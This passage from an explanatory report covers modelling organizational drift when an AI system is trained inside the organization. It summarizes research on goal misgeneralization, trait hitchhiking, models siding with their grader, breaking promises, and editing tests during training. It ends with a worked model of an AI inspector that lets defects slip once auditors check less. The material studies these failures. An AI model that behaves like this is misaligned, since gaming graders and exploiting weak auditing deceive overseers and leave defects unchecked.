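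One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by treating it as permanent. But governments use such credits to bring spending forward in a slump, so companies expect the credit to end and buy while it lasts. Lucas compared a permanent credit with one that is typically available for a year and then absent for five. When the temporary credit came into force, it increased the amount of equipment companies wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent one did. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would make the ratio somewhat smaller, but the standard estimate could still be several times too low.

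Lucas was concerned with parameters that are right until the policy changes, whereas Rahmandad and Sterman found that fitting simple equations to a complicated epidemic gave parameters that were wrong from the start.

Drift models face the same difficulty. Suppose a plant inspects at random times, and a modeller correctly estimates that each extra inspection per month reduces skipped checks by 5%. Managers then double the inspections but publish the schedule. Workers learn to do the checks only on inspection days, so the 5% estimate no longer applies.

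Training the simulated workers does not solve this by itself. The factory workers finish learning before the first inspector arrives, and they respond to inspectors according to a script. The critique therefore applies to the estimate of 23% fewer accidents as much as it would to an estimate from a model without learning.

Lucas thought that people's responses could still be predicted when a policy is a clear rule that they know and understand. If officials instead make a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the new policy only gradually, and an outside observer cannot predict how they will interpret it.

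### Learning to respond to a changing policy

*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a general framework developed at the bank JP Morgan, addresses the critique with a two-layer simulation. The outer layer sets conditions, such as a tax rate, and the agents in the inner layer observe them and choose what to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond.

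The agents train under many different conditions and receive the current ones as an input. A household trained with many tax rates learns how to respond to the rate it sees, so the modeller doesn't have to retrain it when the tax changes, as they would if it had trained only with a 20% tax. The outer layer usually learns as well, with the program alternating between improving the leader's choices and improving the followers' responses so that each adapts to the other.

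Evans and colleagues tested the framework on four economic problems:

| Test | Outer layer and its reward | Inner agents and their reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax policy | A government sets taxes to maximize the households' total reward | Households choose how much to work and save, and gain from spending but lose from working | Higher total reward than without taxes |
| Matching real prices | A calibrator adjusts how costly it is for producers to process information, to match prices from an experiment with people | Producers earn more for better price forecasts | Average error of 0.005, against 0.013 with perfectly rational producers |
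| Market stability | A regulator sets a tax on entering or leaving a market, to reduce swings in demand | Traders gain by entering when the market is not crowded | Smaller swings at seven of nine market sizes |
| Different preferences | A sampler varies how much a dealer values profit against market share | The dealer sets prices and earns a weighted mix of the two | One policy closely matched five that were trained separately |

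In the tax test, households worked less, earned higher wages, spent more and saved less. A model with fixed household behavior could have calculated the tax each household would pay, but not these changes.

None of the tests is about safety, but the same approach could be used to study it in the factory model. A worker would observe how often inspections happen and lose points for being caught in a danger zone. The modellers would vary the inspection frequency during training and could then find out whether more inspections make workers careful in general or only better at avoiding the inspector.

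This would answer the critique only for the kinds of change that the modellers included. For example, simulated workers trained under frequent and rare inspections would not have learned how to respond to cameras. Evans and colleagues also approximate the best responses and leave for other work the question of when the two layers settle into an equilibrium. Their agents see the conditions that affect them, such as the tax rate, much as Lucas required, but workers in a real plant may have to guess what the new policy is.

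### Predictions that change their own data

In ADAGE, a separate outer layer changes the conditions. A trained system can also change its own conditions because people act on its output. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. The bank charges more interest to customers it predicts are risky, the higher payments cause more of them to default, and the bank trains its next model on those defaults.

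Their framework describes this with a function D(θ). The symbol θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears when people use that model. A loss function, ℓ, measures the error of a prediction. Retraining means finding the parameters with the lowest average error on the data that the current model produced:

θ<sub>next</sub> = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), where the data Z come from D(θ<sub>now</sub>)

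A model is performatively stable if θ<sub>next</sub> equals θ<sub>now</sub>. Retraining returns the same model because it is already the best fit to the data it helped create.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose there are two groups of customers. The bank predicts that the riskier group will default with probability 0.5 + θ and the safer group with probability 0.5 − θ. In fact, the riskier group defaults with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ, because a worse prediction means higher interest, and the safer group with probability 0.3 − 0.25θ. Each retraining sets the prediction to the default rates that the bank has just observed, so

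θ<sub>next</sub> = 0.2 + 0.25 × θ<sub>now</sub>

Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and settles at about 0.267. The bank now predicts that 76.7% of the riskier group will default, and 76.7% do, so a check of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong. But only 70% would have defaulted if the bank had treated both groups alike, and more retraining will not reveal the difference.

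The model with θ at 0.4 has the lowest average squared error, about 0.170 compared with about 0.179 for the stable model. It predicts a default rate of 90% when the actual rate is 80%. Its predictions are too extreme, but they push the two groups further apart, which makes individual customers easier to predict. A bank that searched all possible models for the lowest error would therefore choose this model over one that describes its customers correctly, because of how it changes them.

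#### When retraining settles down

In the loan example, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable value by three quarters. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε (epsilon) limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ (which here has nothing to do with discounting) measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
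- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. The condition requires people's reaction to the model to be weak compared with how strongly the data determine the best parameters. The proof also requires γ to be above zero, a property called strong convexity. Neural networks generally lack this property, so the theorem can guide expectations about them but doesn't guarantee that retraining converges. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey from 2026, likewise notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails.

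Retraining on the latest data can instead make a forecast alternate forever. Suppose every driver avoids a road if the forecast chance of a jam is at least one half, and takes it otherwise. If the forecast is 0, everyone takes the road and there is a jam. The retrained forecast is 1, so everyone stays away and the road is clear. The next forecast is 0 again, and no value in between is stable either.

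The jump at one half causes the problem, and organizations often create such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The rule of inspecting every machine with a perceived risk above 40 creates the same kind of jump. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction decides whether an inspector comes, so the data can change abruptly however good the model is.

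Farina and Perdomo found a way around this by choosing at random among the models that appeared during training, instead of looking for one stable model. They proved that this mixture becomes stable if the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. In the traffic example, a forecaster that trains on all past days instead of only the latest one produces forecasts that approach one half, some leading to a jam and some to a clear road.

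A fault predictor could be stable even in an unsafe plant, provided its predictions fit the faults people record there. The basic framework also requires that deploying the same model twice produce the same data. A plant doesn't meet this requirement because it has stocks, such as accumulated wear. If a model's predictions keep inspectors away from a machine for a year, that year's wear remains after the old model is restored. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, which is closer to what a drift model would need.

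### What learning costs the modeller

Putting several learners in one simulation makes each harder to train, because its surroundings keep changing for reasons it can't see. For example, one worker may learn that a corridor is quick because nobody else uses it. Then others learn the same thing, the corridor fills up, and the first worker's estimates are wrong. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs used a single learner partly to avoid this problem. With several, they could not have told whether a habit came from the reward or from the learners' reactions to one another.

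Modelers often train one neural network for all the agents and give it each agent's characteristics as an input. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 20 simulated households. Sharing a network makes training faster and can make it steadier, and households with different characteristics can still behave differently. But whatever one household learns becomes available to all of them at once. In a model of drift, this could hide how slowly a shortcut spreads from one crew to the next, which is what the model is meant to study.

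The choice of learning algorithm can also affect the result. In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) note that such simulations can have several equally good policies, so two correct training runs may produce different ones. They compared eight algorithms that set lockdowns and vaccination drives for 1,000 simulated people, and ranked them on a mix of reward and other measures. The two that ranked last when good masks were plentiful ranked first and second when good masks were scarce. A modeller who tried only one algorithm in one scenario could easily attribute a result to the epidemic when it came from the algorithm.

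The obvious precaution is to repeat the training with different algorithms and random starting points, but this takes a lot of computing time. Sharpanskykh and Haest could run their ground crew model 3,000 times because its rules were already written. In ContagionRL, each learner trained for eight million steps, and the published experiments, with a single learner among 40 people, took about 100 hours of training. A sensitivity analysis that changed the reward or the surroundings would have to retrain the learner for every setting, or else test a policy trained under different conditions.

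### Who writes the reward

Despite these costs, behavior learned under a fixed reward (case 3 in the earlier list) is established practice in simulation. Gabriele and colleagues checked their learning households against economic models with known solutions. A single household learned to work and spend almost exactly as in the textbook solution. A group of 20 identical households reproduced the results of a standard model of many households, although nobody has proved that independent learners always reach such an equilibrium. A modeller can therefore replace a written rule with a learned one and, at least in simple cases, confirm that the learning worked.

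Gabriele and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the arbitrary choice of a behavioral rule. It moves some of that choice into the reward. Each household scores

log(consumption) + b × log(1 − labor)

where *b* is the value of free time. In some of their experiments *b* was 5, and in others it was 0, which describes a household that places no value on free time at all. The households work out how much to work, but Gabriele and colleagues decided what work costs them.

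The dealer in ADAGE comes closest to an agent whose reward changes. The outer layer varies the weight on profit from 0 to 1, and the dealer's prices change accordingly. But Evans and colleagues chose the reward's two components, profit and market share, wrote the formula that combines them, and gave the dealer the current weight as an input. No amount of training can make the dealer earn reward for something else, such as keeping a particular customer. The goal the dealer's network learns is a separate question, as it was for the maze program trained on red doors.

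## What changes when the objective itself is trained

Knowing the reward that Evans and colleagues chose for the dealer is not enough to tell what its network learned to aim for. This makes no difference as long as every aim the network could have learned leads to the same prices, but it starts to matter when conditions change, as they do in an organization that drifts.

### The argument from identical past behavior

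The case for modelling the objective, and not just the behavior, has four steps:

1. Two trained components can make the same choice in every situation so far, although one serves the intended aim and the other serves something that happened to accompany it.
2. In some situations that have not come up yet, they would choose differently.
3. Drift produces new situations. People leave, workloads rise, and checks that everyone used to do become rare.
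4. A drift model that represents the component only by its past choices gives the same forecast for both. Where their choices differ, the forecast is wrong for at least one of them.

Drift separates the two components only if it breaks the correlation that made them look alike. If drift at a plant consists of longer working hours, and neither component relied on anything that hours affect, both will behave as before. The correlations to worry about are those that depend on people's habits, because drift changes habits. The component can also break a correlation itself, since people react to its output, as the bank's customers did to higher interest rates.

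The same problem exists with people. The old guard's careful work at the aircraft maintenance company looked like commitment but was largely a defense against the managers. Passenier and colleagues, however, could draw on interviews and an insider's account. Later tests showed that questioning a trained network about its motives is less reliable.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is researchers' term for when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. A program playing a video game got a reward for collecting a coin, and the coin was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

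Højmark and colleagues also mention a 2018 medical case that is closer to what an organization might face. A program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Such a program can become less accurate when a hospital's patients change, even if nobody has modified it.

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment. The coin game showed that the same thing happens in real training, but not how often. The researchers could also expose the problem by moving the coin, whereas a plant manager usually does not know which feature of the plant corresponds to the coin's position.

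In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured a similar effect in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between training runs, from 10% to 90%.

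The researchers then tested each model on 512 questions, asking each question twice with a different wrong hint, and measured how much more often the model chose an answer when the hint suggested it. After training on only 1,600 questions, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

Doing the arithmetic and taking the hint did not earn exactly the same reward in training, because even the best hints were wrong one time in ten. A model that could do the arithmetic reliably would have scored higher by ignoring the hints. This model was very small, so it probably earned more reward by taking the hint than by attempting the arithmetic. An organization that looked only at the model's scores with good hints would have seen it usually get the answer right, and would have discovered the problem when the hints got worse.

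### Would a complete record be enough?

If nobody retrains a network, a complete record of what it does in every possible situation would, in principle, leave nothing for an objective to explain. The network's output depends on its input, its fixed weights and perhaps some random sampling.

The list would be very long, though. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a plant affect a decision, they can combine in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.05 million, ways. A system that makes 100 decisions a day would need almost 29 years to encounter every combination, even if none repeated. Drift also moves the plant toward combinations that have rarely come up before.

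Staff can fill some of the gaps by testing the network on invented situations. But they have to choose which situations to test, and a guess about the objective helps. For example, someone who suspects that a network follows hints will think of giving it wrong hints.

Retraining is a more serious difficulty for the skeptic. Two networks can produce the same output in every situation and still have different weights, so the same new training data can change them in different ways. Even a complete record of a component's current behavior would not determine its behavior after the next round of training.

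In many ordinary cases, next year will be like last year and nobody plans to retrain the component. A rule fitted to the component's past choices is then easy to build and probably accurate enough.

### Do trained networks have objectives?

A network may also contain nothing that deserves to be called an objective. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing language models by their cognitive patterns instead. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences what it does, often only in certain contexts. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any trash it sees in front of it. Training gives some patterns more influence and others less. Betley argues on practical grounds that this language may be a better fit for what training does than the current language.

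Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several idealized motivations that training could favor, such as seeking reward over a whole task or for each individual action. It predicts that real systems will have blurry versions of these.

The argument from identical past behavior does not depend on clear-cut objectives, because two collections of patterns can also agree in every past situation and differ in a new one. A network with a coherent objective will probably pursue it competently in situations nobody has seen. A network with a collection of patterns is harder to predict, because the modeller can predict its behavior only where they know which patterns will be active.

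Current models seem to be somewhere in between. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal activity that distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader (the automated process that scores its output), the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is evidence that information about the grader guides what the model does, but not that a single objective governs all its behavior. Højmark and colleagues treat such tendencies as a matter of degree that can vary from one kind of task to another.

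### Measuring a shift during training

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research investigated whether training makes models more inclined to do whatever the grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

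So the researchers changed what the model took to be true about the grader:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional world. In this world, for instance, the grader prefers code with single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
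3. Both copies get the same programming tasks. If the copies differ in the direction of their graders' preferences, the model is siding with the grader.

The conflict between the two parties is necessary because, in early experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. The documents also never describe how an AI system behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate.

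The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a training run that included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot to cover different coding styles and pairs of parties. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When neither party was the grader, the results changed little across snapshots, so the later snapshots were not simply more responsive to the documents in general.

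Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke it, in about 300 runs per condition. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
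|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's honesty depended much more on the grader in the late snapshot than in the early one. When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late snapshot was more honest than the early one, so someone who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

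The results were similar in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests during training by Redwood Research. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 in its original version, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, however, and the increase was uncertain on some kinds of task. The method also gave a questionable result on three of four sets of tasks, where a model deliberately trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. Training on the documents also creates a new model, so any conclusion about the original depends on the assumption that the documents changed only the intended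 beliefs.

Describing the grader's preference in the prompt had worked less well. Some models identified the situation as a test. One chose the user's preference because, according to its written reasoning, graders would reward that.

### Four ways to represent a trained component

A modeller who wants to include such a component in a drift model has at least four options:

| Representation | What it captures | What it loses |
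|---|---|---|
| Every weight is a stock | The whole training process | Any readable meaning, and the chance to run the model many times |
| Shares of competing traits | How training makes some behaviors more common | Traits that nobody listed |
| One number for a named aim | A gradual shift toward a known wrong aim | Every other aim, and differences between tasks |
| The real trained model runs as an agent | Behavior that nobody foresaw | Easy repetition, and an explanation of the result |

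#### Every weight as a stock

Training is already a stock-and-flow process. Each weight, *w*, is a stock, and every update is a flow that changes it slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error, *E*:

dw/dt = −η × dE/dw

where η (eta) is the learning rate. The equation for perceived risk in the plant example is a special case. If a manager's error is *E* = ½(A − R)², the equation becomes dR/dt = η(A − R), which is the same as (A − R)/τ when η = 1/τ. The manager with a six-month delay is, mathematically, a network with one weight.

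A system dynamics model could therefore include a learned optimizer in principle, but the optimizer's size makes this difficult. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's language model has 501.3 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 processors. Repeating that training 200 times, the number of times Dulac and colleagues ran their model of NASA's authority, would take more than 15 years on the same hardware. The result would also be hard to interpret, because no single stock represents the objective.

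A much smaller set of stocks might be enough for some purposes. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single direction of change in the weights accounts for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Change in this direction is also close to linear, so early snapshots can predict later ones. But two components with different objectives can perform equally well, so a simplification that preserves performance could discard the part of the weights that distinguishes them.

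#### Shares of competing traits

A modeller can ignore the weights and track how common certain behaviors are. Soubki and colleagues show that, under training, the average level *T* of any trait changes according to an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here *s* measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω (omega) is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The first term, a covariance, is positive if outputs with the trait become more likely. The second term covers changes in *s* for the same output, so it is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the output alone, such as whether an answer matches a hint.

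Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint (*s* = 1) and half do not (*s* = 0). An update makes the first kind 1.2 times as likely (ω = 1.2) and the second kind 0.8 times as likely (ω = 0.8). The average of ω × *s* is 0.6, the average of ω is 1 and the average of *s* is 0.5. The covariance is 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of hint-following answers rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if hint-following is not part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues call it trait hitchhiking, and their estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they measured.

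The Price equation does not predict the next change by itself. As *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out, it is a form of accounting that divides a change into parts. A simulation also needs a rule for which outputs become more likely. A common choice is the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p × (q − v)

where *p* is the trait's share, *q* is its average reward and *v* is the average reward of all the competing traits. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) includes a proof that a very large population follows this equation if its members copy others who succeed, and under a simple learning rule a single learner follows it on average. A modeller could therefore use the same equation for mechanics who copy one another's shortcuts and for a trained component.

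The equation also shows how a trait can become hard to reverse. Suppose a model follows hints 10% of the time, hints are right 75% of the time, and the model's own answers are right 50% of the time. Following hints has an advantage of 0.25, so its share passes 90% after about 18 units of training time and reaches 99.96% after 40. If the hints then become right only 25% of the time, the share is still 99.5% after 10 more units, and it takes about 31 units from the change to fall to half. The longer the hints stayed good, the longer the recovery takes, and the share barely falls for most of that time.

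This is because a trait's share grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, and answers that ignore the hint have become so rare that training seldom has one to strengthen. A trait that is absent can't spread, which Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation. The component in a drift model could therefore never develop a trait that the modeller left off the list.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test the arguments about these pressures, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

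A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training may favor reward-seeking. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it is rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. This may be because a trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced less often when there are more kinds, while reward-seeking is reinforced on all of them. If this also holds outside the toy model, a company that retrains its system on a wider range of jobs to make it more reliable could also make it more inclined to seek reward.

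Drift in the organization can affect these shares because selection continues after training. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a customer gives the next job to the copy of an AI agent that finished the last one, while a platform shuts off a copy that breaks a rule. In this account, selection depends on how often each action earns a reward in each situation, whoever gives it. If managers gradually stop objecting to shortcuts, shortcuts earn rewards more often, and copies that take them get more of the work.

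A single share for the whole component can hide differences between tasks. Reflection trained its model on tasks such as customer service, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties to stop this. A drift model would need a separate share for each kind of work and a rule for how a trait spreads between them.

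#### One number for a named aim

The simplest way to model a trained objective is with a number between 0 and 1 for how much weight the component gives to a particular wrong aim, such as the grader's approval. This number resembles the dealer's weight on profit, except that training would change it during the simulation. It could be one more stock in something like the nine-module NASA model, and a sensitivity analysis would take almost no extra work.

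However, the modeller would have to write the equation that changes the number, so the objective would still be a goal that moves by formula (case 2 in the earlier list), even if the formula describes training. Measurements from real training runs could justify the formula, but the four o3 snapshots from one run are too few. The 78-point difference in the promise-breaking test also does not give a weight of 0.78, because the same model responded differently in other tasks.

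The intended aim may also change. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks to recalibrate its automated judge. Raters of early, weaker versions of the model cared most about whether an answer covered everything, but as the model improved, they cared less about that and more about whether the answer stayed focused. In the first version of this training, the model's scores on a separate test peaked early and then collapsed as it exploited flaws in the program that calculated its reward. The company and its model were adjusting to each other with a delay, so a drift model would need one stock for what the raters value and another for the model's own aim.

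#### The trained model as an agent

The modeller can also put a real trained model into the simulation, as *Workerville* does with its simulated employee. The modeller then doesn't have to guess its objective, list its traits or write a decision rule. If the model does something unexpected when supervisors become careless, the simulation can show it.

But if a real model's weights stay fixed, it follows a fixed rule and its objective does not change, although its behavior can still change as its memory fills up. To represent an objective that shifts, the modeller would have to retrain the model inside the simulation on the records the simulated organization produces. Language models may also recognize a simulation as a test, as some did in the experiments with graders, and then behave differently than they would in a real plant.

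The work would also be hard for other researchers to repeat. Agent-based models are difficult to reproduce even when people write all the rules, because published descriptions often leave out details such as the order in which agents act. *VISA* (He, 2026) proposes describing every model in eight linked tables, with 19 rules that a computer can check. One table lists what each agent can observe, and another gives the functions it uses to make decisions.

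He tested the method on three existing models. Two could be rebuilt in another programming language from the tables alone. He could not reproduce the third, an industrial model, even though it passed all 19 checks, because it relied on a proprietary movement library and unavailable data.

A commercial language model would be a larger obstacle of the same kind, because the missing part would be the decision rule. The tables could record the model's exact version, instructions and settings, but if the company withdrew that version, nobody could run the simulation again. A model with published weights, such as Reflection's, avoids this problem. The table of what each agent observes would be especially useful here, because the modeller would have to state whether the trained model can see any sign of being graded.

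Tracking the shares of a few traits seems the most practical choice for simulations that cover years, because the shares can respond to changes in the organization and the simulation still needs little compute. The modeller could run the real trained model in selected situations to estimate how common each trait is and to look for traits missing from the list.

### STAMP and trained controllers

STAMP can include a trained component because its controllers can be programs. Each controller has a model of the process it controls and a control algorithm that determines what it does. An engineer could find both in the Mars Polar Lander's software, where the model falsely indicated that the craft had landed and the algorithm had a rule to shut down the engine on landing. In a trained network, both are somewhere in the same weights, with no record of which part is which.

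The distinction is still useful. In effect, Højmark and colleagues changed the network's model of the process and watched what its control algorithm did. The result also points to the possibility that the process the network controls includes its own grader, a fault that a safety analyst might not think to look for. An AI system that approves maintenance work could learn to make decisions that score well, and the condition of the equipment would matter only as far as it affected the score.

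A STAMP diagram of such a system should also include training, one level above the network. Developers control the network through data and rewards and receive test results. In Walkerton, reports about bacteria stopped reaching the officials who needed them. A reward-seeking network's test results still reach the developers, but they can look the same as those of a network that does what the developers intend. DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues' version of STAMP's hazard analysis for systems with learned parts, similarly extends the control loops to cover the network's development.

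Retraining also creates a problem for the people who supervise the network, because they need to understand accurately how it behaves. Their experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. A system dynamics model could represent their understanding as a stock that falls with each retraining and recovers slowly as they work with the new version. Their understanding would not fully recover if updates came faster than they could learn.

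Part of the hazard analysis doesn't depend on the network's objective. An analyst can ask how an AI system that approves maintenance work might fail at each of its responsibilities, as Dulac and colleagues did for NASA's authority, and get a list of dangerous decisions. Working out when the system would make them is harder. The analyst would have to test the system under conditions that engineers don't normally count as part of a plant, such as whether the system has information suggesting that someone will check its decision.

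## A worked model of an inspection system whose objective shifts

Suppose a plant uses a trained AI system to look for defective parts, and human auditors recheck some of its work. The auditors gradually check less, and the plant keeps retraining the system on its graded results. A model with two stocks, one for auditing and one for the system's objective, is enough to show how these changes interact. The model is an illustration made for this report, with invented parameters, and nobody has fitted it to a real plant.

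### The inspector's choice

The trained inspector catches a share *q* of the defects, using q²/2 units of effort (time and computing power), so the last few defects take more effort to find than the first few. Auditors check a random share *c* of the inspector's work, and the inspector gets credit only for the catches they confirm.

If the inspector values every defect it catches, it maximizes *q* − *q*²/2. The slope is 1 − *q*, so it chooses *q* = 1 and catches every defect. If it values only its graded score, it maximizes *cq* − *q*²/2. The slope is now *c* − *q*, so it chooses *q* = *c*. It can't tell which parts the auditors will check, so it becomes less thorough with all of them.

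An inspector can also have a mixture of the two aims. With weight *w* on the graded score, it maximizes

(1 − w)q + w × cq − q²/2

which gives

q = 1 − w(1 − c)

The inspector therefore misses a share *w*(1 − *c*) of the defects. For example, if auditors check half the work (*c* = 0.5) and *w* is 0.5, the inspector misses 25% of the defects.

If auditors check everything, *c* is 1 and *w* drops out of the formula. All inspectors then catch every defect, whatever their value of *w*, so their records are identical, as in the argument from identical past behavior.

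Misses occur only when the aim is wrong and the work is unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a product of the same form for a whole economy. They calculate harmful AI output by multiplying how far the systems have departed from human intent, the share of their work that nobody can verify, and the total work they do.

### How auditing changes

The share of work that auditors check changes at the rate

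dc/dt = −δc + g × c × w(1 − c)

The term −δc represents erosion, which shrinks auditing by a fraction δ (delta) every month when there are no misses to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several ways this happens when people review the work of AI agents. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills they need. Oversight can weaken unnoticed long before any specific failure gets through. *c* is therefore best read as the share that auditors actually check, which may be smaller than the share they sign off.

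The other term is recovery. The inspector misses a share *w*(1 − *c*) of the defects, and the auditors find a share *c* of those misses. Each discovery makes the plant check more, and *g* measures how strongly it responds. Misses in unchecked work don't affect auditing, however much damage they do.

### How training changes the aim

Training changes *w* in whatever direction raises the graded score, R = cq − q²/2. A small increase in *w* affects the score only by changing *q*:

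dR/dw = (c − q) × dq/dw

From the formula for *q*, dq/dw = −(1 − c), and *q* − *c* = (1 − c)(1 − w). Substituting both gives

dR/dw = (1 − c)²(1 − w)

If training moves *w* along this slope at a speed η (eta), then

dw/dt = η(1 − c)²(1 − w)

The factor 1 − *w* is how much further *w* can rise. It is zero when the inspector's objective consists only of its score.

The factor 1 − *c* appears twice for different reasons. With less auditing, a change of aim has a larger effect on the inspector's work. The inspector also spends more effort without credit, so a given reduction in effort raises its score by more. The push toward the wrong aim therefore grows with the square of 1 − *c*, and is 25 times as strong when auditors check 50% of the work as when they check 90%. If auditing stayed at 90%, *w* would take more than a century to rise from 0 to 0.5. At 50%, it would take about four and a half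 years.

Catalini and colleagues also treat alignment as a stock that declines when people can't verify what AI systems do. In their equation, it declines in proportion to the gap between what the systems can do and what people can check. They chose that form directly, whereas the squared gap in this model follows from the inspector's costs and score, so a different cost formula would give a different equation for *w*.

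In the model, *q* adjusts to *c* immediately, while *w* changes over years. Economists have long used this two-speed structure to study how preferences evolve. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces it to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992, in which preferences determine behavior, behavior determines success, and success determines which preferences spread. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people likewise settle into optimal behavior quickly, while their preferences evolve slowly.

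For a trained network, the fast adjustment is an assumption, because between rounds of training the network can adjust only if it has some information about how much the auditors check. The assumption is at least plausible, since the late o3 snapshot that Højmark and colleagues tested changed its behavior according to what it believed about its grader.

### Three runs

All three runs start with auditors checking everything. Auditing erodes by 2% a month (δ = 0.02), and its response to detected misses is *g* = 0.1. Where the aim can change, the training speed is η = 0.05.

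With *w* fixed at 0, the inspector always values every defect. There are no misses to restore auditing, so *c* decays as exp(−δt), but the inspector still catches every defect.

With *w* fixed at 1, the inspector optimizes only its score from the start. Auditing declines until erosion and recovery balance, at 1 − δ/g = 0.8. The inspector then misses 20% of the defects.

In the third run, *w* starts at 0 and training changes it. This run has no simple formula, so the figures come from stepping the two equations forward numerically. Each cell in the table shows the share of work that auditors check, followed by the share of defects the inspector misses.

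| Month | *w* fixed at 0 | *w* fixed at 1 | *w* trained from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 62% checked, 0% missed | 82% checked, 18% missed | 63% checked, 2% missed |
| 60 | 30% checked, 0% missed | 80% checked, 20% missed | 46% checked, 21% missed |
| 87 | 18% checked, 0% missed | 80% checked, 20% missed | 53% checked, 27% missed |
| 120 | 9% checked, 0% missed | 80% checked, 20% missed | 64% checked, 24% missed |

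For the first two years, the run with training looks almost the same as the run with a perfect inspector. Auditing has fallen by more than a third, but *w* is only about 0.06. The push on *w* then grows because so much of the work is unchecked.

Auditing reaches its lowest point, about 46%, around month 57. At that point the inspector misses 20% of defects, just enough for recovery to offset erosion. Auditing then increases, but at first *w* rises too fast for it to compensate, so misses continue to climb until they peak at about 27% around month 87.

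The return is slow, and in month 180 the inspector still misses about 21%. The share can't fall below 20%, because at 20% auditing would stop increasing while *w* kept rising, so misses would go up again.

The trained inspector's peak is worse than any point reached by the inspector that had the wrong aim from the start. That inspector misses defects early, so the auditors keep checking. The trained inspector does excellent work for two years, which is long enough for auditing to decline before its aim has shifted much. The share of defects that get past both inspector and auditors follows the same pattern, peaking at about 13% with the trained inspector and never exceeding 4% with the other.

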